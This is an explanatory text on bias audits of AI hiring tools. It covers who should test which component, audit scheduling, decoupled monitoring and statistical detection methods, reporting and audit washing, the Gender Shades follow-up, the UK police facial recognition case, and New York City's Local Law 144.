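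Many gaps found in these audits are small. In the invented example, the impact ratio is 0.96, well above the four-fifths threshold. But if a model screened a million Black applicants, a gap of two percentage points would mean 20,000 fewer interviews. The real number could be higher or lower, because matched tests often use closely competing candidates, and names may matter less when one applicant is much stronger than the rest. The auditor should therefore present such a total as an illustration and measure the actual effect from decision records.

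### Who should test what

A hiring tool may combine a developer's model, a vendor's product and an employer's cut-off. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) points out that each part can pass its own test while the whole system discriminates. For example, suppose the résumé-reading software fails on 10% of résumés from group A and 20% from group B, perhaps because more people in group B have foreign qualifications. The model then recommends 50% of group A's readable résumés and 43% of group B's. The impact ratios for the two steps are 0.89 and 0.86, both above the 0.8 minimum set by the four-fifths rule. But only 45% of group A and 34.4% of group B get through both steps, a ratio of 0.76, which is below the minimum.

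Someone therefore has to test the whole system as well as its parts. A sensible division of the work would be:

| Who | What they control | What they should test | What they should share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model | Matched inputs on common hiring tasks | Results, prompts and model version |
| Vendor | Prompts, filters and scoring | Matched inputs through the finished product | Measures used, known weaknesses and notice of changes |
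| Employer | Job criteria, cut-off and final decisions | Impact ratios for its own applicants | Settings and decision logs, with the auditor |
| Independent auditor | None of these | The whole system with the employer's settings, then each part if there is a gap | Findings, with everyone who can fix the problem |

The employer is best placed to commission the audit of the whole system, because it has both the settings and the applicants' records. It needs the vendor's cooperation, so the purchase contract should require that cooperation and new tests after model updates.

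The party responsible for a problem that an audit finds may be unable to fix it. An employer usually can't retrain a vendor's model, and a vendor may not control the employer's cut-off. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps in open models to less than 2.5 percentage points by altering the internal calculations that represent race and sex, but only someone with access to the model's internals can do this. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend that contracts specify who must correct each kind of bias, by when and at whose expense.

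The courts are beginning to divide legal responsibility in a similar way. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the judge in the Workday case accepted that the company could be an "agent" of its customers, because they had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Strydom reports that this covers what Workday's own AI does, but not screening on criteria that an employer chose. The court has not yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. An employer should record which AI features it switched on, what criteria it set and why, since the vendor's audit may not cover those choices.

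## Scheduling audits and monitoring a system in use

An employer has to decide both who will audit its hiring tool and when. An early audit can lead to more changes because the design is not yet settled, but auditors have less to examine. By the time they have plenty of evidence from real applicants, the tool may already have harmed some of them.

### What an auditor can check at each stage

| Stage | Evidence available | What the auditor can check | What the finding can still change |
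|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Job descriptions and project plans | Whether the tool will predict what the employer wants to know | Whether to build or buy the tool |
| Data | Training records and notes on their origin | Which groups are missing, and whether past ratings were biased | What data to collect |
| Training | Trial models and their test results | Whether a fairer model performs about as well | Which model to use |
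| Release | The finished model and test data | Matched inputs, and impact ratios at the planned pass mark | The pass mark, and whether to launch |
| Use | Decision logs and complaints | Selection rates for real applicants, and what recruiters override | Settings, suspension, and a second look at rejected applicants |
| Change | The old and new versions | Whether the same applications get different results | Whether to accept the update |
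| Retirement | Logs and stored models | Whether the records are complete | What to keep, and for how long |

External audits mostly take place after development, according to a University of Tokyo study group (Ema, Sato and colleagues, *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, 2023). The group suggests that audits may also need to cover planning, because deciding whether to build a system at all is important. An auditor involved that early should question the design but not propose one.

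Two pilot audits in *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) show how timing limits the evidence available to auditors. One examined software that recommends settings for a safety component. It was almost ready for sale, and the auditors could no longer get some of the data and models used to develop it. The other examined the vision system of a robot for helping elderly people. That project was at such an early stage that the relevant data and models were not available yet, but the developers learned what to document for the next audit. A developer can avoid the first problem with little effort by storing a copy of the data and the model at each stage of development.

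### Why an audit expires

An audit describes a tool, its settings and its applicants during a particular period, and any of these can change afterwards.

Audit results can change even when nobody reports changing the software. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search for candidates on a commercial platform and draw up shortlists for employers. The data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from 2017 to 2022. Over that time, the gap between the shares of men and women shortlisted fell from about 6.5 percentage points to less than 1.3, so the result of a single-year audit would have depended on the year chosen.

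The agency also shortlisted a smaller share of all candidates, about 9% in 2022 compared with 18% in 2017. This explains only part of the change, since halving both groups' rates would have left a gap of more than three points. The rest could be due to different candidates, different habits among the staff, or changes to the platform. There was no record of retraining, but the agency could not see how the platform worked, so the vendor might have altered it without the agency knowing.

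Retraining can reduce bias or increase it. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) followed models that predict death, pneumonia and readmission to hospital within 30 days of surgery, using 1,739,666 cases from US veterans' hospitals. The researchers trained the models on data from 2013 and checked them by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The gaps between groups changed over time, both in the original models and in versions the researchers kept updating. During these changes, updates sometimes restored fairness and sometimes made the gaps worse. Updates affected overall performance more than the gaps, so a developer who checks only overall performance after an update could easily miss a change in bias.

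An employer can also make an audit out of date without changing the model. It might raise the pass mark when more people apply, or start screening supervisors with a tool that the auditor tested on warehouse workers.

The tool's own decisions affect later data too. If it rejects everyone with a career break, and a new model is trained on data about the people the employer hired, that data will contain no examples of such people succeeding.

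This kind of feedback can also hide bias. Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply, and the tool selects 200 men and 120 women, an impact ratio of 0.60. Women hear about the results, and the next year 160 of those with low scores don't apply. The tool selects 120 of the remaining 240, so the ratio rises to 1.00 although no more women get interviews than before. An auditor should therefore track how many people from each group apply, as well as their selection rates. In Barcelona, people aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the labour force but were absent from the data. The cause may have been an error in the dataset, but selection rates alone would not have revealed the absence.

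### When to audit again

Ema and colleagues say that audits are normally annual, partly to fit with other audits, though riskier systems may need them more often. Scheduled audits help catch gradual changes that would otherwise go unnoticed. But if a tool changes in February, waiting until a December audit is too long.

Benbouzid and colleagues recommend that auditors set the conditions for the next audit when they report on the current one. Their examples are a fixed period, use of the system in a new social context, and a build-up of complaints. For a hiring tool, the conditions could be:

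| Event | First check | Full audit needed if |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor retrains or replaces the model | Run the same stored applications through both versions | Impact ratios differ by more than an agreed amount |
| The employer moves the pass mark | Recalculate the ratios from the logged scores | Any ratio falls below the agreed minimum |
| The employer uses the tool for a new job or in a new country | Compare the new use with the last audit's scope | The scope does not cover it |
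| Different people start to apply | Recalculate the ratios for recent applicants | The results have changed and the reason is unclear |
| Complaints build up | Look for a common cause | The tool may be that cause |
| Monitoring produces an alert | Investigate the alert | Nobody can explain it within 30 days |

Most of the first checks take hours or days, so an employer can run them often. They depend on the vendor announcing updates in advance and keeping the old version available, and the purchase contract should require both.

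### A decoupled monitor

Someone has to notice these events. A monitor that is separate from development could work as follows:

1. The employer's system sends a copy of each log entry to a store that neither the vendor nor the employer's developers can edit. Group data sit in a separate file.
2. The auditor's code calculates the agreed measures on a fixed schedule. Any change to the measures or alert thresholds needs a date and a reason.
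3. Alerts go to a named person outside the development team who has the power to suspend the tool. The auditor gets a copy.
4. That person investigates and closes each alert in writing, giving the cause, the action taken and the evidence. An alert that stays open too long goes to senior management.
5. The auditor occasionally adds invented records with a known gap to a copy of the data, to check that the monitor produces an alert.

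In the European Union, the limits on sharing sensitive data may mean keeping the store on the employer's premises.

For the imaginary call-centre employer, a closed alert might read:

> Alert 7 was raised on 3 August 2026 after the impact ratio for women fell to 0.71 in July. On 1 July the employer had raised the pass mark from 60 to 68. The logged scores give a ratio of 0.89 at the old mark. The employer restored the old mark on 5 August, and recruiters are reviewing everyone who scored from 60 to 67 in July. The head of compliance closed the alert on 12 August.

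The review covers men as well as women, because reopening only the women's applications would itself treat people differently by sex. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend that employers reassess past candidates when they discover bias, set thresholds for suspending a system, and decide in advance who may modify it. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that there is no time to fully retrain a model already in use. The first response will therefore usually be to change a setting, return to an earlier version or switch the tool off.

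This design is still largely untested. Galdón-Clavell proposes a similar "continuous evaluation layer", run by the deployer with independent support, but did not build one in Barcelona. Vadlamani and colleagues also propose continuous auditing without testing it on a live system. In 2025 NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Its report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), found that validated methods were only beginning to emerge. Participants were unsure what to measure, how large a deviation should trigger action, and what to do after an alert. Requiring written closure at least makes an employer decide what to do after each alert.

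### Monitoring by the developer

| | Developer's monitor | Decoupled monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the measures | The developer | The auditor, in advance |
| What data it uses | The model's inner workings, and results from many customers | One employer's logs, including final decisions |
| Who gets the alerts | Engineers | A named person outside the development team |
| Main strength | Fast diagnosis and repair | Harder to ignore or alter |
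| Main weakness | The developer can quietly drop a measure or loosen a threshold | It may show that results changed without showing why |

A vendor that pools results from 50 employers may detect a fault months before any single employer could. But participants in the NIST workshops asked how much anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are common. Pymetrics, for example, said it checked its models after release, but Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact.

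It makes sense for both the vendor and the auditor to monitor the system and compare their figures. If the vendor reports an impact ratio of 0.92 for a month and the auditor's code gives 0.78, either one of them has left out some applicants or they used different pass marks.

### Whether a continuous auditor stays independent

An auditor who runs a monitor all year learns the system well and can spot problems early. But the monthly fees may bring in more than a single audit, and people who work together every week find it harder to criticise each other. The auditor also becomes part of the employer's safeguards, so if the monitor misses a problem, the auditor has a reason to overlook it in the yearly audit.

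Benbouzid and colleagues considered having auditors and developers work side by side throughout a project. They thought the cost would be justified only for high-risk systems, and expected the relationship to remain slightly adversarial. Galdón-Clavell proposes that independent providers support the deployer's monitoring while formal audits continue separately. She works for the audit firm Eticas, which could gain business from this, but separating monitoring support from auditing is sensible.

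The safest arrangement is for one firm to run the monitor and another to do the periodic audit, which should include checking the monitor. The monitoring firm should measure and report results without advising on repairs or deciding whether to close an alert. If the employer can afford only one firm, hiring it for a fixed term of two or three years and giving the next auditor access to the monitoring code would reduce the risk.

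### What a month of data can show

Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply each month, and the tool selects 50% of the men and 45% of the women. The impact ratio is 0.90. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is:

> Interval = ratio × *e*^(±1.96 × SE), where SE = √[(1 − *p*₁) ÷ (*n*₁*p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) ÷ (*n*₂*p*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the selection rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants. The standard error, SE, is about 0.075, and the interval runs from about 0.78 to 1.04. One month of data is therefore compatible with both equal selection rates and a ratio below four-fifths. Six months of data at the same rates narrow the interval to about 0.85 to 0.96, which excludes both possibilities.

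However, combining months makes the monitor slower to detect a change. If the women's selection rate fell to 35% in the sixth month, that month's ratio would be 0.70, but the six-month ratio would still be 0.87. An auditor should look at both ratios.

Small groups need longer periods. If only 20 people from a group apply each month and the tool selects 45% of them, the monthly interval runs from about 0.55 to 1.48. A year of data on that group gives the same precision as one month of data on a group with 400 applicants. When there are too few data on a group to reject the assumption that the tool is fair, which Ferrara calls the "no-power zone", the monitor should show "too few data" instead of a pass.

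### Control charts and false alarms

Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. With twelve independent monthly tests of an unbiased tool at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With three independent comparisons each month, it rises to 84%. People who keep getting false alarms will soon stop reading the alerts.

A control chart, a method from factory quality control, sets wider limits. The auditor plots each month's ratio and investigates only if it is more than three standard errors from its usual level. For a tool with a usual ratio of 0.90, the limits are about 0.72 and 1.13, and the chance of a false alarm over a year is only about 3%. But if the true ratio fell to 0.80, the chance of a monthly ratio falling below the lower limit would be only about 9%, so detecting the fall would take 11 months on average.

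A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small shortfalls. Each month the auditor calculates how many standard errors the ratio is below 0.90, subtracts 0.5 to allow for noise, and adds the result to a running total that never goes below zero. The monitor produces an alert when the total passes 4. In this invented example, one standard error is about 7.5% of the ratio:

| Month | Impact ratio | Shortfall in standard errors | Running total |
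|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 1.4 | 4.7: alert |

No single month comes near the control chart's limit of 0.72, but five low months in a row are unlikely to be due to chance. With these settings, a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 takes on average between four and five months to detect, and a false alarm occurs about once in 28 years.

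Both charts detect change, so they can miss unfairness that stays constant. If a tool's ratio stays at its usual 0.70, neither will produce an alert, so the monitor also needs a minimum acceptable ratio. The limits should come from the employer's own data. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* found that an alert threshold tuned on one set of data worked poorly on another, and warns that an overly sensitive threshold floods reviewers with alerts.

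### Tests that allow constant checking

Sequential tests let an auditor check the results after every applicant without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) explains one such test through an imaginary gambler who thinks the tool is biased.

Suppose the gambler starts with $1. For each randomly chosen pair of one man and one woman, she bets 10% of her money that the tool will select the man and reject the woman. If it does, she gains 10%. If it selects only the woman, she loses 10%, and if both get the same result, her money stays the same. When the tool selects men and women at the same rate, gains and losses are equally likely. The chance that she will ever reach $20 is then at most 5%, however long she plays, so the auditor can treat reaching $20 as evidence of bias.

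With selection rates of 50% and 45%, she would win 27.5% of the bets and lose 22.5%. Her money would typically reach $20 after about 1,200 pairs, or three months of applicants. If the rates were 50% and 30%, and she bet 40% of her money each time, she would need about 73 pairs, or less than a week of applicants. A gap a quarter of the size generally takes about 16 times as long to detect. Real tests are somewhat slower because the auditor doesn't know the best stake in advance. Chugg and colleagues' method adjusts the stake as results come in and can bet in either direction.

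This version of the test will eventually detect any lasting gap, even a trivial one. Chugg and colleagues offer another version that ignores gaps up to a chosen size. If the tool selects 50% of men, following the four-fifths rule would mean ignoring gaps of up to ten percentage points.

The researchers tested the betting method on credit, census and insurance datasets, but not on a live system. Repeating an ordinary test without correction produced far too many false alarms. Halving the permitted error rate for each new test was safer but slow, since by the twelfth test the permitted rate would be about 0.001%. The betting method generally did better than either. In one experiment, it detected the change when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. It is less dependable for temporary problems, and may miss a gap that opens for a few weeks and then closes.

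Sequential tests can also reduce the number of queries an auditor needs when access is limited. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) tested models that predict whether a person earns over $50,000, allowing a gap of five percentage points between men and women. When the real gap was about 17 points, their test detected it in every run, after about 200 queries on average, compared with 4,000 in a fixed test. When the gap was about 9 points, the test needed around 2,400 queries and was still inconclusive in 25% to 30% of runs. The method does not guarantee a particular error rate. For a tool whose gap is close to the allowed limit, a large fixed sample is still better.

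### When true outcomes arrive late or never

Selection rates are available immediately, but an employer may need a year to learn whether it hired good people. The study of veterans' surgery could check error rates every quarter because the predicted outcomes occurred within 30 days. The Barcelona agency, by contrast, did not systematically collect information on what happened after it sent employers a shortlist.

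When outcomes arrive late, the auditor should group people by the month of the decision and compare the groups at the same length of time after it. Bad outcomes often arrive first. An employer might record a dismissal after two months but a good appraisal only after twelve, so recent recruits will look worse than earlier ones if the auditor counts all the outcomes received so far.

Tests that depend on outcomes also have fewer records to use. Comparing true positive rates, for example, uses only people who turned out to be qualified. Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested for equal true positive rates on one dataset where the real gaps were about 8 points, above the limit of 5, but 70% to 80% of runs were inconclusive.

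If outcome data never become available, the auditor can track selection rates and the spread of scores in each group, and have recruiters judge a small random sample blind each month. A widening gap between the recruiters' judgements and the tool's scores for one group is a reason to investigate, although the cause may be a change in the recruiters rather than the tool.

### When group labels are missing

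In Barcelona, 24% of the records did not include the candidate's gender. Missing labels are a particular problem for monitoring because a change in which candidates state their gender can look like a change in the tool.

Suppose the tool still selects 200 of 400 men (50%) and 180 of 400 women (45%). After the employer makes the question about sex optional, 100 of the women skip it, including 45 whom the tool selects. The employer later fills in the answer for everyone it interviews, but the other 55 women, whom the tool rejected, remain unlabelled. The records now show 180 selections among 345 women, or 52%, compared with 50% of men, so the gap seems to have disappeared although the tool hasn't changed.

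To avoid this, the monitor should use only labels recorded before the tool made its decision. It should also track the share of applicants without a label and their selection rate. If either changes sharply, the auditor should calculate the range of impact ratios that the missing labels allow before drawing any conclusion.

An auditor can also test the tool without any information about the real applicants, by running the same set of invented applications, with known demographic groups, through the live product each month. If the scores of these applications change by more than the tool's normal random variation, the vendor or the employer has changed something. If those scores stay the same but selection rates for real applicants change, it is more likely that the applicant pool or the pass mark has changed. The auditor should keep the set secret and replace part of it regularly.

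## Reporting the findings and getting them acted on

An auditor has to describe the findings precisely enough that they are hard to exaggerate. Someone with power over the tool then has to act on them.

### What the report should contain

Readers need to know how an auditor got a result to judge what it means. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that auditors disclose who they are, what they examined, their methods, the access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work.

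For the imaginary call-centre employer, the entries for one job title might read:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2 of the résumé-scoring tool, with a pass mark of 60 |
| Scope | Recommendations and interviews in New York City, but not job offers |
| Data | The employer's log from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026, extracted by the auditor |
| Counts | 4,200 men, 4,400 women and 1,000 people who did not state their sex |
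| Result | The tool recommended 50% of men and 45% of women, an impact ratio of 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 0.94) |
| Unknowns | The tool recommended 470 of the 1,000 unlabelled applicants, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.73 to 1.13 |
| Departure from the plan | The pass mark was 68 from 1 July to 5 August, so the auditor reports those weeks separately |
| Auditor's interests | A fixed fee from the employer, and no other business with the employer or vendor |
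| Limits | No data on disability, and work records only for people the employer hired |
| Required actions | By 31 December 2026, recruiters finish reviewing the applicants whom the higher pass mark excluded |

The employer might want to announce that "an independent audit found the tool free of bias". The evidence contradicts this, because the whole confidence interval is below 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between men and women. The auditor also had no data on disability. A sentence that the evidence does support is longer:

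> Excluding the five weeks when the pass mark was higher, the tool recommended 45% of the women and 50% of the men who stated their sex. The impact ratio of 0.90 is above the audit's minimum of 0.8, but the ratio for all applicants could be below it because about one in ten did not state their sex.

The auditor should write this summary, and the contract should require the employer to quote it in full whenever it advertises the audit.

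### Writing for different readers

| Reader | What they have to decide | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Whether to keep, change or suspend the tool | The worst result, its likely cause, the options and a deadline |
| Regulator | Whether anyone broke the law | Results for every group, the criteria, and a list of evidence the auditee refused to supply |
| Affected people | Whether to complain or ask for a review | The jobs and dates covered, the result for their group in plain words, and a contact |
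| Researchers | Whether the result is right | The audit plan, definitions, code and counts |

One report can serve all four if it has a short summary and a technical annex, but the summary must not soften the results. In December 2025 the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for policing, published an independent test of the face recognition software that police use to search custody photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) acknowledged that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups in its results. Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives the false positive rates as 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The highest rate was more than 100 times the lowest, which people who read only the summary would not guess.

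### Whether to publish bad results

Publishing an audit's findings lets applicants, customers and competitors see a problem, which puts pressure on the company to fix it. But lawyers for rejected applicants can also use a published impact ratio of 0.6 to start building a discrimination case. A detailed report might also reveal trade secrets or identify people in very small groups.

Some companies have lawyers commission or conduct the audit, hoping that legal privilege will keep the findings out of court. Birhane and colleagues describe a law firm that markets much of its AI work as "privileged and confidential", which makes it hard to tell what the work achieves. Privilege may protect a lawyer's advice, but generally not the decision records behind it.

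One objection to mandatory publication is that it could deter honest audits. If an employer risks a lawsuit by looking for bias and risks nothing by not looking, the sensible commercial choice is not to look. This objection is serious where audits are voluntary but weaker where the law requires them, although the employer still has a reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

One answer is a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who meet certain conditions. The early draft of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits, whether or not they had fixed anything. A narrower safe harbour in the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets lenders keep the results of some voluntary discrimination tests confidential if they correct the problems they find. A similar rule for hiring could spare employers a regulator's fine if they reported a problem and fixed it by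 a deadline, while leaving applicants free to sue.

Other safe harbours protect outside auditors, whom Birhane and colleagues describe as especially vulnerable to corporate retaliation. These are easier to justify because they don't take rights away from people harmed by a tool.

Auditors can also give a company advance notice without letting it block publication. Security researchers often tell a company about a flaw privately, give it time to respond, and then publish. The best-known bias audit of face analysis software followed the same procedure.

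### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. The test photographs showed members of parliament, with a much more even mix of sexes and skin types than the usual datasets. *Gender Shades* found that all three products were least accurate on darker-skinned women. IBM's classified only 65.3% of them correctly, according to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*.

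On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent the companies the paper with the company names removed. They published it with the names in February 2018, and the New York Times covered it. IBM released a new version of its system 66 days after receiving the paper, and Microsoft and Megvii released theirs after about six months.

In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, adding products from Amazon and Kairos. *Actionable Auditing* reports the results. The gap in the table is the highest error rate minus the lowest among four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

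| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | No result | 8.7% | No result | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No result | 6.6% | No result | 22.5 points |

Amazon and Kairos are an imperfect comparison, because nobody had tested their products in 2017 and they may have been improving too. But the three named companies all improved most for darker-skinned women, and IBM and Microsoft mentioned the study when announcing their new versions. The audit very probably caused at least some of the improvement. Naming several competitors at once may have helped, since none of them would have wanted to be the last to respond.

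The follow-up also shows why a company shouldn't evaluate its own fixes. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%.

The improvement was in guessing people's sex, however, which is a different task from recognising who they are. The large racial differences that NIST later found were in recognition. One of the repairs also caused a new problem, because IBM tried to make its training data more diverse by collecting photographs from Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

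### Which audits lead to consequences

*Gender Shades* had an unusually clear effect. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms and consultants. They found that only some of these audits led to accountability.

Journalists' audits had the most impact. For example, they led to the abolition of a liver transplant allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. They also helped bring about a US Justice Department settlement that required Facebook to stop using a tool that targeted housing advertisements. Campaigners often got results by going to court. Birhane and colleagues mostly could not find a clear effect from consultants' audits.

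An audit's goals, design and communication mattered more than when it took place or whether the auditor was an insider. Audits were more effective when they named a particular product and made specific demands. Many academic papers did neither. Only 14% of the abstracts for studies of particular products, models or algorithms mentioned accountability.

These findings don't give a success rate for each type of auditor, because outside academia Birhane and colleagues chose prominent organisations, whose successes are well known. The review would probably have missed a consultant's confidential report that persuaded a company to drop a tool. The advice to be specific is still sound, because a manager can ignore a general warning about fairness more easily than a request to retrain version 4.2 by March.

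### From finding to remedy

Publicity worked on IBM and Microsoft because they had reputations to protect and competitors to worry about. An employer's screening tool rarely attracts that much attention, so the audit contract or the law should specify what happens next:

1. **Receipt.** The auditor sends the report to a named manager who has the authority to suspend the tool, and sends serious findings to the board or regulator too.
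2. **Response.** Within a fixed period, such as 30 days, the manager accepts or disputes each finding in writing.
3. **Repair or withdrawal.** The employer fixes the problem or stops using the tool, and reviews past decisions that the problem may have affected.
4. **Re-test.** Someone who did not make the repair repeats the original measures on new data.
5. **Sanction.** If the employer misses a deadline or the tool fails again, a regulator can fine the employer or ban the tool. If the fault is the vendor's, the employer can withhold payment.

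The British police case shows what can happen when most of these steps depend on the organisations using the system. The software, made by Cognitec, compares a suspect's picture with about 19 million custody photographs. Police forces and other agencies use it for around 25,000 searches a month. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software.

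Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the facial recognition software was more likely to produce false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. Their national council made the software require a closer match, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Wilding and Boffey revealed in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the council reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of losing leads.

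The police had a valid concern, since some of the lost matches might have identified the right person. But the reported figures don't separate correct matches from false ones, so they can't show whether the extra leads justified the extra false matches. The council, which represents the forces that wanted the leads, also made the decision without outside scrutiny.

Responsibility was also divided. The Home Office commissioned the test as the system's provider, while the police forces using the system had the legal duty to consider equality, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025). Another answer on the same site shows that ministers knew of the bias from October 2024 and had the final report by April 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only about a week before its *Statement on the National Physical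 Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), which called the delay "disappointing".

The Home Office eventually responded to the audit by buying a replacement that, according to its summary, can run without significant differences between groups. It also asked the police inspectorate to investigate. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* explains that Cognitec had already replaced the face-finding technology used in the version the laboratory tested. An update might therefore have helped, but confirming that would have required a new test.

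In November 2026, more than two years after the first warning, the inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), they also found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, not evidence. The same month, the government announced plans in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) for an independent oversight body with powers to enforce standards. If Parliament creates this body, someone outside the police could insist that the algorithm be fixed.

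### Using an audit to contest a decision

An audit of group results can't prove that a tool treated a particular person unfairly. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. If it had recommended women at the same rate as men, 20 of the 70 rejected women would have been recommended, but the audit doesn't show which 20.

A rejected applicant can still use the audit. She can check whether it covers the version, job and dates that apply to her, then ask the employer for her score, the pass mark and any record of a recruiter's review. If the audit found a problem that could have affected her, she has a good reason to ask for a fresh decision by someone who hasn't seen the score. If the employer refuses, she can take the group figures to a regulator or a lawyer, who can look for other people in the same position. The American Civil Liberties Union brought a case of this kind in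 Idaho and won an injunction against benefit cuts that an algorithm had determined for people with developmental disabilities.

None of this helps people who don't know that a tool assessed them. According to Bot Mutiny, Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said British police were not logging their face recognition searches, so people could become suspects without realising why. Employers should therefore tell applicants which tool they use and where to find its latest audit.

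A favourable audit should not count against someone who complains. A tool with equal selection rates can still misread one person's résumé.

### Audit washing

Audit washing means using an audit to suggest that a system is sound when the audit did not show that. The German Marshall Fund warned that a poor audit can distract from the harm a system does, or even excuse it. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal audits easily become "safety-washing", and that external audits are better but need credible standards.

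The usual example is ORCAA's audit of HireVue, in which HireVue decided what ORCAA would examine. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings and complained that the audit was too general to support specific demands. HireVue stopped analysing applicants' faces, but only after a privacy group filed a formal complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission, so the audit deserves limited credit.

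Audit washing isn't always deliberate, because a marketing department can turn a careful conclusion into a false one just by shortening it. A reader who sees the words "independently audited for bias" can check several things:

- **The scope.** An audit of sex and race is no evidence about age or disability, and an audit of one product is no evidence about the vendor's others.
- **The version and dates.** The vendor may have retrained the model since the audit.
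- **The people left out.** The 2025 pymetrics summary, for example, left out about two-thirds of applicants.
- **The level of detail.** Pooled results can hide large gaps in individual jobs.
- **The auditor's own words.** If the vendor writes "unbiased" and the auditor wrote "met the criteria", the vendor is overclaiming.
- **What changed.** A vendor that acted on its audit should be able to name the problems it fixed and who re-tested them.

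If the vendor won't show a buyer the full report, even under a confidentiality agreement, the buyer should give the audit no weight.

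## What audit laws require and how New York City's has worked

Laws can require audits and make employers publish them. One reason to do so is that job applicants lack the leverage of a company buying a hiring tool, which can refuse to rely on an audit it hasn't seen in full. New York City was the first to pass such a law for hiring tools. Its council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

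### Which tools the law covers

Under Local Law 144, an employer or employment agency may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The law covers only tools that produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement.

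The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. According to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law applies only if the employer does at least one of these things with the output:

1. relies on it alone;
2. gives it more weight than any other criterion;
3. uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a recruiter's opinion.

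Suppose two employers use the same résumé-scoring tool. The first needs an audit because it gives the score more weight (40%) than an interview (35%) or experience (25%). The second doesn't need one because it weights the score and the interview equally, at 50% each. Applicants to either company have no way of knowing the weights.

The rules also cover only techniques in which a computer helps choose the inputs and how much each one counts, so a scoring formula whose weights a manager set by hand is not covered.

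### What the auditor has to report

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median. The auditor does this by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for every combination of the two. With two sexes and seven racial and ethnic groups, a full audit contains 23 impact ratios. It must also include the number of people left out because their sex or race is unknown. The law does not require audits to cover age or disability, or to give separate results for each job.

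An auditor may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate, from which a reader can work out the ratio. The exclusion is meant to prevent misleading results from tiny groups, but a percentage is a poor way to do that. An audit of 168 people has to include the ratio for a group of four, which means almost nothing, while an audit of 150,000 people may omit a group of 2,900, which is large enough for a reliable result.

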